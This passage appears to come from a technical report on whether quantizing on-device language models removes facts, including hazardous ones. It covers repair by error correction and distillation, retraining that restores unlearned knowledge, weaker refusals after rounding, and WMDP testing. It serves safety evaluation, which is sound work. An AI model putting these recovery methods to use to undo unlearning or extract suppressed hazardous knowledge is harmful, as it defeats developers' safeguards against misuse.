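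In practice, the original weight can be harder to bound from its code. The codes at the ends of the range also cover every weight that was clipped, so their intervals have no outer limit. GPTQ adjusts weights before rounding them, so the original weight may lie outside the interval for its code.

A model can work nearly as well as before even though almost none of its weights are exactly right, because many of the errors cancel. Suppose a layer computes an output from 4,096 inputs, each of size 1. If every weight were off by 0.01 in the same direction, the output would be off by 41. If the errors were independent, with a typical size of 0.0058, the output would be off by only about 0.0058 × √4,096 = 0.37.

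Better software can't recover what rounding discarded. Let F be a fact, W the original weights, Q the low-bit file and R anything that someone computes from Q. The mutual information I(F; W) is the number of bits that W reveals about F. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, states that

I(F; R) ≤ I(F; Q) ≤ I(F; W)

No calculation on the low-bit file can produce more information about a fact than the file already contains, unless the calculation also uses another source that depends on the fact, such as an encyclopedia or another model whose weights encode it.

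*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses mutual information to define when unlearning has removed a fact. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the fact is gone, the weights do not differ predictably from those of a model that originally learned the wrong year. The same definition works for rounding. A fact F is erased if I(F; Q), its mutual information with the low-bit weights Q, is zero. If the fact is only outranked, the low-bit weights still contain information about it, so repair can bring it back to first place without violating the theorem.

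Outside information can narrow the interval. A second copy of the same weights, rounded with a different step, might place the weight between 0.015 and 0.045. The two intervals overlap between 0.03 and 0.045, a range that is a quarter narrower than the first interval but still contains dozens of possible values.

If the maker started from a public model, that model can help much more. The typical rounding error in the example is almost 200 times larger than the average change that unlearning made to the weights of Mishra and Mehreen's Llama 2 model, so the weights from before unlearning would be an excellent estimate of the weights after it. But that estimate leaves out the small changes between the two models, and the low-bit file has lost most of them too. Someone could get very close to the original weights and still miss whatever the maker had added or removed.

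### Correcting the errors with the original weights

EoRA, the method that failed to repair Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit models, corrects part of the rounding error without training. Liu, Khadkevich and colleagues (2024), in *EoRA*, start from the error itself, ΔW = W − Ŵ, where W is a layer's original weight matrix and Ŵ is the rounded one. They then find two small matrices, B and A, that make the size of

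ΔW*X* − BA*X*

as small as possible, where *X* is the layer's input on some calibration text. The low-bit model then uses BA like one of Apple's recovery adapters.

A standard matrix decomposition finds the best B and A in minutes, prioritizing errors in the directions that the calibration inputs use most. At rank 128, the correction for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 6% as many weights as the matrix itself. But the calculation begins by subtracting the rounded weights from the originals, so someone who has only the low-bit file can't do it.

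On Llama3-8B rounded to 4 bits with GPTQ, EoRA recovered 34% of the accuracy lost on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, 35% of the loss on GSM8K and 52% of the loss on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. At 3 bits, it recovered between 32% and 38%. Part of the 3-bit gain on ARC-Challenge only brought the model back to chance, since its score rose from 20.9% to 31.7% and guessing would be expected to score 25%.

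Half of the calibration text for each of these tests came from the benchmark's own training questions, so the correction concentrated on inputs like those in the test. It would probably help less with rare facts, which rarely appear in ordinary calibration text.

EoRA also assumes that a layer receives the same input in the low-bit model as in the original, although rounding in earlier layers has already distorted it. *Align, Then Correct* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) corrects the whole difference between the two outputs, W*X* − Ŵ*X̂*, where *X̂* is the distorted input. It then adjusts the correction according to how well the repaired model predicts text. This method also needs the original model.

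At 2 bits, their method reversed 51% of the increase in perplexity for Qwen3-8B and 84% for Qwen3-4B, measured on web text not used for calibration. The best earlier method reversed 31% and 63%, respectively. These models used a 2-bit format that encodes several weights together and still worked before the repair, unlike the collapsed models on which EoRA failed. However, lower perplexity is weaker evidence that a model's recall has been restored than that its fluency has.

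### Training the low-bit model to imitate the original

To repair a model by distillation, researchers usually train the low-bit model, called the student, to match the predictions of its 16-bit original, the teacher. For each token of the training text, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions,

Σ *p*_teacher × ln(*p*_teacher / *p*_student)

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Ordinary training text supplies only the one token that came next, whereas the teacher gives a probability for each of the alternatives.

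Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, used distillation to recover accuracy in several NVIDIA models stored in a 4-bit format with one scale factor for every 16 values. Rounding the largest, the 49-billion-weight Llama Nemotron Super, lowered its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 46.0 to 32.3, and distillation on about 0.3 billion tokens raised it to 45.6. The scores after distillation are probably somewhat too high, because in each experiment the team tested the ten checkpoints with the lowest validation loss and kept the one that did best on the benchmarks.

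Repair is less complete at lower bit widths. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) describes training low-rank adapters by distillation while the rounded weights stay frozen. In one test, two of the three feed-forward matrices in each layer of Qwen3-4B were stored at 3 bits per weight and everything else at 16. The adapters recovered 35% or 48% of the MMLU score lost to quantization, depending on the training text.

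| Repair | Model | Test | Original | After rounding | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EoRA | Llama3-8B, 4 bits | ARC-Challenge | 50.4 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 34% |
| EoRA | Llama3-8B, 3 bits | GSM8K | 36.2 | 0.5 | 11.9 | 32% |
| Distillation | Llama Nemotron Super, 4 bits | AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 45.6 | 97% |
| Distillation | AceReason Nemotron 7B, 4 bits | AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 69% |
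| Distillation into adapters | Qwen3-4B, partly 3 bits | MMLU | 68.3 | 65.6 | 66.5 to 66.9 | 35% to 48% |

None of these tests measures whether the model can supply an obscure fact. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) rounded Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights to an average of 2.79 or 1.88 bits, after which the models scored zero on five mathematics and programming tests. Distillation made them useful again, but it restored short answers better than long derivations, in which a model has to build on its own earlier output. This hints indirectly that factual recall, which takes only a short answer, may be among the easier abilities to repair. But a model can also score well on short questions by using common knowledge.

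Someone without the original can still train the low-bit model on ordinary text, but this may make the model worse. When Xin and colleagues trained the 4-bit AceReason model on text without a teacher, its AIME 2025 score fell from 58.7 to 46.1. The model had gained much of its mathematical skill through reinforcement learning, and the training text came from an earlier stage of its development. A person repairing an extracted phone model would probably know even less about how its maker had trained it.

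### Using a published original or relative

Extracting weights from a phone and restoring them to full precision is unnecessary for some models, because their makers already publish the 16-bit weights. Anyone can download these for Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4, along with the low-bit versions.

In other cases, such as Gemini Nano 4, only a related model is public. If both models learned a fact before their training diverged, the public one may still reproduce it at 16 bits even if the phone version doesn't. The public model will lack anything that only the phone version learned.

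Mistral made the leaked model by extensively retraining Llama 2, and according to VentureBeat, the result approached GPT-4 on one benchmark. Llama 2 was public, but it was a poor replacement for the leaked model because no one could recover Mistral's training from it.

A related model could also be the teacher in distillation. Xin and colleagues tried this on a model with 9 billion weights, using a larger relative with 12 billion as the teacher. The repaired model scored between 0.2 and 1.7 points lower on three tests than when its own original was the teacher. The repaired model would also have learned some of the relative's knowledge, including facts that its original may never have contained.

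### What changes with quantization-aware training

When a maker rounds a finished model, the low-bit version approximates the better 16-bit version. With QAT, the maker optimizes the low-bit model itself. The training software keeps a higher-precision copy of each weight, rounds it every time the model runs, and applies each update to the copy, so small updates can add up until the rounded value changes. If the rounding step is 0.02 and the copy of a weight moves from 0.048 to 0.052, the rounded value goes from 0.04 to 0.06.

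The loss in quantization-aware training depends only on the rounded weights, so it is the same whether a weight's full-precision copy is 0.041 or 0.049, provided both round to the same value. The copy's exact value partly reflects which updates happened to come last, so recovering it would not necessarily recover any extra facts. The unrounded weights might even work worse than the rounded ones, because the model never used them to compute its outputs during training.

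The 16-bit model from before quantization-aware training (QAT) may well reproduce facts that the shipped model has lost. But QAT can move weights by more than half a step, so the intervals in the low-bit file may not contain the earlier weights.

QAT can also change a model's behaviour without changing how well it predicts text. Xin and colleagues measured this on Llama Nemotron Super. After QAT, its average loss on held-out text was 0.408, the same as the original's, but its predictions differed from the original's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.311. After distillation, the loss was slightly higher, at 0.416, but the divergence was only 0.004. A developer who looked only at the loss would conclude that QAT had restored the original more fully than distillation.

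Google trained the QAT version of Gemma 3 on the original model's predictions, so it is probably closer to the original than a version trained only on text would be. Someone who extracted both the 2-bit weights and the recovery adapters from an iPhone would have a model that Apple had already repaired with far better resources than theirs, so there is probably less left for them to recover.

### Telling a restored fact from a newly taught one

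When a repaired model answers a question, the repair has restored the fact only if it was still in the low-bit weights. The model may instead have learned it during the repair. Liu and colleagues trained EoRA's correction further on MathQA's training questions, and the 4-bit model's score rose from 34.1% to 56.0%. The untrained 16-bit original scored 40.1%. Since repair can't restore knowledge that the original never had, at least 15.9 points of the gain must have come from the training. The fairer comparison is with the original after similar training, when it scored 53.6%.

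Even with distillation, the choice of repair text strongly affected skills but hardly affected broad textbook knowledge when Sukthanker and colleagues repaired Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its score on GSM8K, a math test, was 45.3% after repair on web text and 63.3% after repair on reasoning examples. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 17.7% after web text and 32.9% after code. Its score on MMLU, which tests textbook knowledge, stayed between 54.8% and 56.0% whichever text they used. This could mean that any text is enough to bring back the facts that remain, or that no repair text contained many of the missing ones.

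Xin and colleagues found that recovery depended much less on the text used for repair. AceReason scored 62.0 on AIME 2025 after repair on code alone, the same as after repair on code and mathematics together. However, it had lost less than five points before repair, so there was little to recover.

The teacher contributed information to the recovery, because its predictions came from the 16-bit weights, so the result doesn't prove that the 4-bit model still had its mathematical ability and only needed a general repair. Xin and colleagues argue that the teacher's predictions contain knowledge about subjects the text doesn't cover. Distillation on random tokens had little effect, with AIME 2025 rising by 1.3 points and two other tests falling slightly, so a teacher can't transfer much through meaningless text. The experiment doesn't show how much of the recovery came from the teacher and how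 much from the 4-bit weights. *Beyond Output Matching* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined what distillation does to a model's internal representations.

A better experiment would repair the low-bit model without a teacher. The researchers would first collect harmless facts, such as the birthplaces of minor poets, that the 16-bit model recalls and the low-bit model doesn't. They would remove every document that mentions one of these facts from the repair text, train the low-bit model on the rest, and test it on the facts again. Any facts it then recalled could not have come from the repair text.

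Some facts would come back by luck, however, just as rounding alone gave Sathyanarayanan and Xu's models some new correct answers. The researchers therefore need to compare the repair with random changes of the same size to the low-bit weights. If 260 of 1,000 lost facts return after the repair and 90 return after the random changes, the repair restored about 170 facts, or 17%. They should also test facts that the 16-bit model never knew, since more correct answers on those would show that the model had become better at guessing.

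Deeb and Roger used this approach to study unlearning. They unlearned a set of facts in Llama 3 8B, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Retraining restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on the held-out facts, so unlearning had mostly hidden them. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing inflates this figure somewhat.

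Deeb and Roger retrained on facts of the same kind as those they tested. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that even unrelated training data restored almost all of the performance that two unlearning methods had removed. With the unlearning method in *RepSelect*, however, training on harmless data raised the probability of the right answers by at most 0.1 points. Training on unrelated data therefore may or may not restore facts lost to rounding. *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* (2023), an early study of whether compression deletes knowledge or only displaces it, tested adapters on 3-bit models. Doubling the size of the adapter changed Llama-7B's average score by about 0.1 points, so the adapter's size was not what limited the repair.

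An even stricter version would use pairs of small models trained on invented people. Each pair's training text would be identical except that one model learns a poet was born in 1948 and the other learns 1949. Researchers would round both models, repair both on the same unrelated text, and repeat this for many poets. If each model tends to give the year it originally learned, that information must have survived in its low-bit weights. If neither does, rounding may have erased the years, or the repair may have been too weak to bring them back.

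## Whether quantization makes hazardous facts in shipped weights safe

Since repairing a low-bit model takes work and may fail, a phone maker might count quantization as a safeguard against misuse of the weights it ships. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. What is dangerous in a small model is mainly rare, specific facts.
2. Quantization removes such facts before other knowledge.
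3. The facts it removes are erased, not just outranked.
4. Nobody can restore those facts or get them from another source.
5. The shipped file is therefore materially safer than its 16-bit parent.

Each premise holds for some facts in some models. The conclusion follows only if all four hold for the same hazardous facts in the same file, and experiments so far haven't shown that they do.

### Whether the danger lies in rare facts

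A model with 3 billion weights is poor at planning and long reasoning, so it would probably be most useful to an attacker as a reference book. Common knowledge adds little danger because anyone can find it elsewhere, so any danger the model adds most likely comes from details that are hard to find.

However, people who evaluate models for these risks test more than recall. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes tests ranging from factual recall to understanding procedures and planning, and Amazon uses WMDP only for recall. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) caution that the biology part of WMDP measures factual knowledge, while real capability may also depend on interpreting images and using software tools. A model could lose obscure facts and keep these other abilities.

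Not all hazardous facts are rare. O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of terms from documents on dual-use biology, which is research that can be used for good or harm. They found that 8.4% of their general training documents contained at least two of the terms. In a shorter second phase of training, which included extra scientific text, 9.4% of documents matched, and a classifier flagged about half of those. Text on the subject is therefore not rare, although individual facts may be. Wang and Bagci found that a fact's survival depends on how common its answer is, so a hazardous fact with a familiar answer could outlast a harmless one with an obscure answer.

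### Whether quantization removes them first

The evidence that rare facts are more fragile is fairly good. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, the capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost, while performance on MMLU's knowledge questions failed earlier than on the average task. Quantization also seems to harm small models most. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised the loss of small models by 1 to 2, compared with a few tenths for large ones. A rise of 1 makes a typical token 63% less probable.

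But the damage varies widely. Five of the 14 models in that study answered questions better at 4 bits. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 99% of its knowledge score with AWQ. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered accuracy on medical multiple-choice questions by 0 to 19.7%, and that neither a model's size nor its medical training predicted the loss.

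Quantization-aware training (QAT) can keep the damage from quantization small even in a tiny model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 0.3 billion weights that averaged 49.59 across 11 tests at 4 bits and 50.00 at 16 bits. The tests cover mathematics and programming as well as knowledge, so the average may not reflect the loss of a few obscure facts.

Quantization can remove rare facts first without removing most of them. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's experiment, the models still gave about half of the answers that no other model had known.

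### When a task needs ten facts

Modest losses could still make a file safer if a dangerous task needs many facts. Suppose it needs ten, and each survives quantization with probability 0.88. That is about the share of correct answers that three of Zhou and colleagues' four models kept at 4 bits. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten survive is

0.88^10 ≈ 0.28

The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, kept only 73% of its answers, which would lower the chance of completing a long task to 4%. A loss that hardly shows on a benchmark could therefore cause most attempts at such a task to fail.

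The calculation assumes that the facts are lost independently, that the model gets one try at each, that only exact answers are useful and that the user has no other source.

Independence is doubtful because the facts needed for one task may be similar. Suppose that in four tasks out of five, each fact survives with probability 0.98, and in the fifth, with probability 0.48. The average is still 0.88, but the chance that all ten survive is now

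0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.48^10 ≈ 0.65

Differences between the facts within a task have the opposite effect. If five of ten facts each survive with probability 0.98 and the other five with probability 0.78, the chance that all ten survive drops slightly, to 26%. Wang and Bagci's results show that some facts consistently survive better than others. How well a fact survived random damage predicted how well it survived GPTQ, with a rank correlation of 0.58, much better than the frequency of its answer did. Their results don't show whether the facts needed for one task tend to be equally likely to survive.

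Repeated sampling helps when the right answer is still fairly likely but a wrong answer is more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 36%, as in the earlier example of Dante's birthplace, the chance that it appears at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.64^5, or 89%. The user must still recognize it among the wrong answers, which may be difficult without already knowing the fact. Sampling can also fail completely, as it did for more than half of the questions in *Inside-Out*.

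Some wrong answers are close enough to be useful. A reader who needs only the decade of a poet's birth loses nothing if the model gives 1949 instead of 1948. Outside references make an even larger difference. If the user can look up any two of the ten facts, the model needs to keep only eight, and the chance of that is

Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.88^*k* × 0.12^(10−*k*) ≈ 0.89, with *k* running from 8 to 10

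| Assumption | Chance of having all ten facts |
|---|---|
| Independent losses, one try, no other source | 28% |
| Half of the lost facts recovered by repeated sampling | 54% |
| Facts in the same task tend to survive together | 65% |
| Any two missing facts available elsewhere | 89% |

These percentages also assume that the parent model had learned all ten facts. If it had learned each one with probability 0.5, it would have all ten about once in 1,000 cases, and quantization would lower that to about once in 3,700. Both versions would nearly always lack at least one fact, mainly because the model was too small to have learned them all.

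### Whether the losses are permanent

Erasure is most plausible when a developer trains a model with low-bit weights from the start, because the model may never learn some facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's tiny models also held no measurable facts after GPTQ rounded them to 3 bits. But at 4 bits, many of the facts that larger models lose appear to be still in the weights, ranked below other answers.

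Strict scoring can make the losses look more permanent than they are. Wang and Bagci made damaged models write each answer twice in a fixed template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke the template, and 79% of those still contained the right answer. When the models had to write the answer only once, they correctly answered 69% of the questions they had gotten wrong in the template format.

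Even if a fact is gone from the weights, the user may be able to supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on abstracts of scientific papers and tested models that had seen little text on the subject. These models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A low-bit model that can still read and summarize could presumably also use facts supplied in the prompt.

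O'Brien and colleagues point out, however, that someone who can search for the text may hardly need the model. Outside sources therefore make a fact less dangerous to leave in the weights, but they also make its absence less of an obstacle to misuse. The facts that matter most are hard to find elsewhere, and a small model is less likely to have learned them.

### Hazardous-knowledge scores at different bit widths

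The most direct test would run WMDP on an ordinary model at 16, 4 and fewer bits, but the available comparisons mostly use models that have undergone unlearning. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) unlearned biology text in Llama-3-8B and then rounded the weights. They used two unlearning methods, negative preference optimization and RMU, which pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction when the model processes unwanted text. Sadhu and colleagues tested a range of unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* applied its method separately at each bit width.

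| Source | Unlearning method | WMDP questions | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Negative preference optimization | Standard accuracy test | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| Fan and colleagues | RMU | Standard accuracy test | 27% | 27% | 26% |
| *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* | Its own method | Average of three subjects | 24.4% | 25.1% | 26.3% |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Redirected activations | Biology | 62.1% | – | 63.8% |
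| Sadhu and colleagues | Gradient ascent | Chemistry | 49.3% | – | 47.3% |

The first three rows provide little evidence about whether quantization removes hazardous facts. Those models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing even before quantization, so they had almost no measurable knowledge to lose.

The last two rows are more informative because unlearning had left much of the knowledge in place. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.3% on biology and 53.3% on chemistry. Rounding the unlearned versions to 4 bits raised one score by 1.7 points and lowered the other by 2. That suggests 4-bit rounding removes little of what WMDP measures in a model of this size. But rounding can also restore knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, which could hide losses in these scores.

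Sadhu and colleagues did not report a 4-bit score for the unmodified model because they said the difference would be trivially zero. Rounding can change any model's answers, so the difference need not be zero, and the second premise depends most on that number.

None of these comparisons goes below 4 bits or uses a model that ships on phones. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Google tested its models with multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards and judged their knowledge to be low. That overall judgment doesn't show how much the 4-bit versions differ from the models they were made from.

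### How multiple choice hides lost recall

WMDP scores can stay high even if a model has lost the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, well above chance. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of 1,273. Many of the answers are also poor tests of rare facts. *RepSelect* notes that the answers are often long or consist mostly of harmless words, and it kept only 189 biology questions.

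Wang and Bagci's results show how much harder it is for a damaged model to produce an answer than to pick one. They describe the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after damage as

*c* = *e*^(−*nh*)

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the task. Under compression, *n* was typically 1.4 times as large for writing an answer as for choosing one. If a model keeps 90% of its above-chance score on multiple choice, it should keep about 0.9^1.4 = 86% when it has to write the answer. If it keeps 50% on multiple choice, it should keep about 38%.

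Fan and colleagues also tested written answers to WMDP questions, but they report WMDP results by bit width only for multiple choice. Before quantization, the two unlearned models in the table had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP. When they had to write their answers, the model unlearned with negative preference optimization conveyed the right fact 2% of the time and the RMU model 16% of the time, compared with 70% for the original model.

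Written answers, by contrast, can make a model seem to have lost more knowledge than it has. When Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, rounded Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits, its score on MMLU-Pro, for which it had to generate its answers, fell from 42.6% to 38.8% with AWQ and to 23.2% with a simpler method. On another test, 42% of the responses from the model rounded with the simpler method were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, up from 3% at 16 bits. Some of its wrong answers may therefore reflect a failure to write coherently rather than lost knowledge. *Attestable Audits* (2025) likewise attributes most of one model's lower MMLU performance at 2 bits to invalid responses.

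A good test would require written answers and score their content separately from their format. It would also include harmless questions of similar difficulty, to show whether the model had lost hazardous facts or the ability to answer at all.

### Willingness to answer

Quantization could remove some of a model's knowledge and still make the model more likely to reveal what remains. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Qwen2.5-7B best maintained its accuracy on one set of medical questions at 4 bits. It also had the largest fall in refusals of harmful medical requests, at 17.8%.

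Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7% of unsafe requests at 16 bits, 19.0% with simple 4-bit rounding and 11.0% with AWQ. The increase with simple rounding is only 13 more answers across 300 requests and could be noise. Still, a fall in factual recall is not enough to show that a file is safer overall.

### Choosing what the model learns

Quantization doesn't distinguish hazardous facts from useful ones. A developer can be more selective by leaving hazardous text out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A milder version used a classifier in the second phase of training to keep documents that matched the list but seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used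 for training.

The filtered models scored at chance when rating each WMDP biology answer separately, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on unrelated benchmarks. The models also largely resisted further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text brought back no measurable hazardous knowledge, though it quickly undid a competing safeguard the team had applied to a finished model.

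Quantization can't restore a fact the model never learned, so filtering the training data has an advantage over unlearning. But the developer would also have to filter the text used later for quantization-aware training and recovery adapters. If the developer trains the phone model to imitate a larger one, the phone model could learn the missing facts from it.

The evidence for filtering comes from models with limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered version once it reached about 50% on the biology questions. A filtered model can also still use hazardous text that someone puts in the prompt.

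Later work has tried to remove knowledge from finished models more durably. *RepSelect* found that unlearning removed more knowledge, and later training recovered less of it, when the weight changes avoided the directions that dominated the training signal. Unlike rounding, which loses knowledge by accident, these methods at least target what the developer wants to remove.

### What to test before release

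The maker should test the low-bit file that will ship, with each adapter that a feature loads. Recovery adapters may bring back facts that the quantized model ranks below other answers, so testing only the base weights could understate what the model can recall. The maker should also test the file without adapters, because someone who extracts the weights can run them that way.

The shipped model itself needs testing, because predictions from other models are not a substitute. After measuring four tasks on a compressed model, Wang and Bagci could predict its accuracy on other tasks with a typical error of 11 to 12 percentage points. That is better than the error of 20 to 21 points from assuming that every ability declined equally, but it is still large for a safety test. With GPTQ, the order in which one model lost its abilities was almost unrelated to the order in another.

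The result needs a comparison with the quantized file's 16-bit parent to show what quantization changed. It also needs a comparison with a smaller, less heavily quantized model of the same file size, to show how much hazardous knowledge the maker could otherwise have shipped in the same memory.

Suppose the parent correctly answers 40% of a set of open questions, its 2-bit version answers 30%, and a smaller 16-bit model of the same file size answers 15%. Quantization has removed a quarter of the parent's correct answers, but the 2-bit version still answers twice as many questions correctly as the smaller model. If the parent was too large for the phone, quantization made it possible to ship that extra knowledge.

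Outsiders also need to know that the published scores were measured on the same model file that is on the phone. *Attestable Audits* proposes running safety benchmarks inside trusted execution environments, a type of protected hardware, so that others can verify the results.
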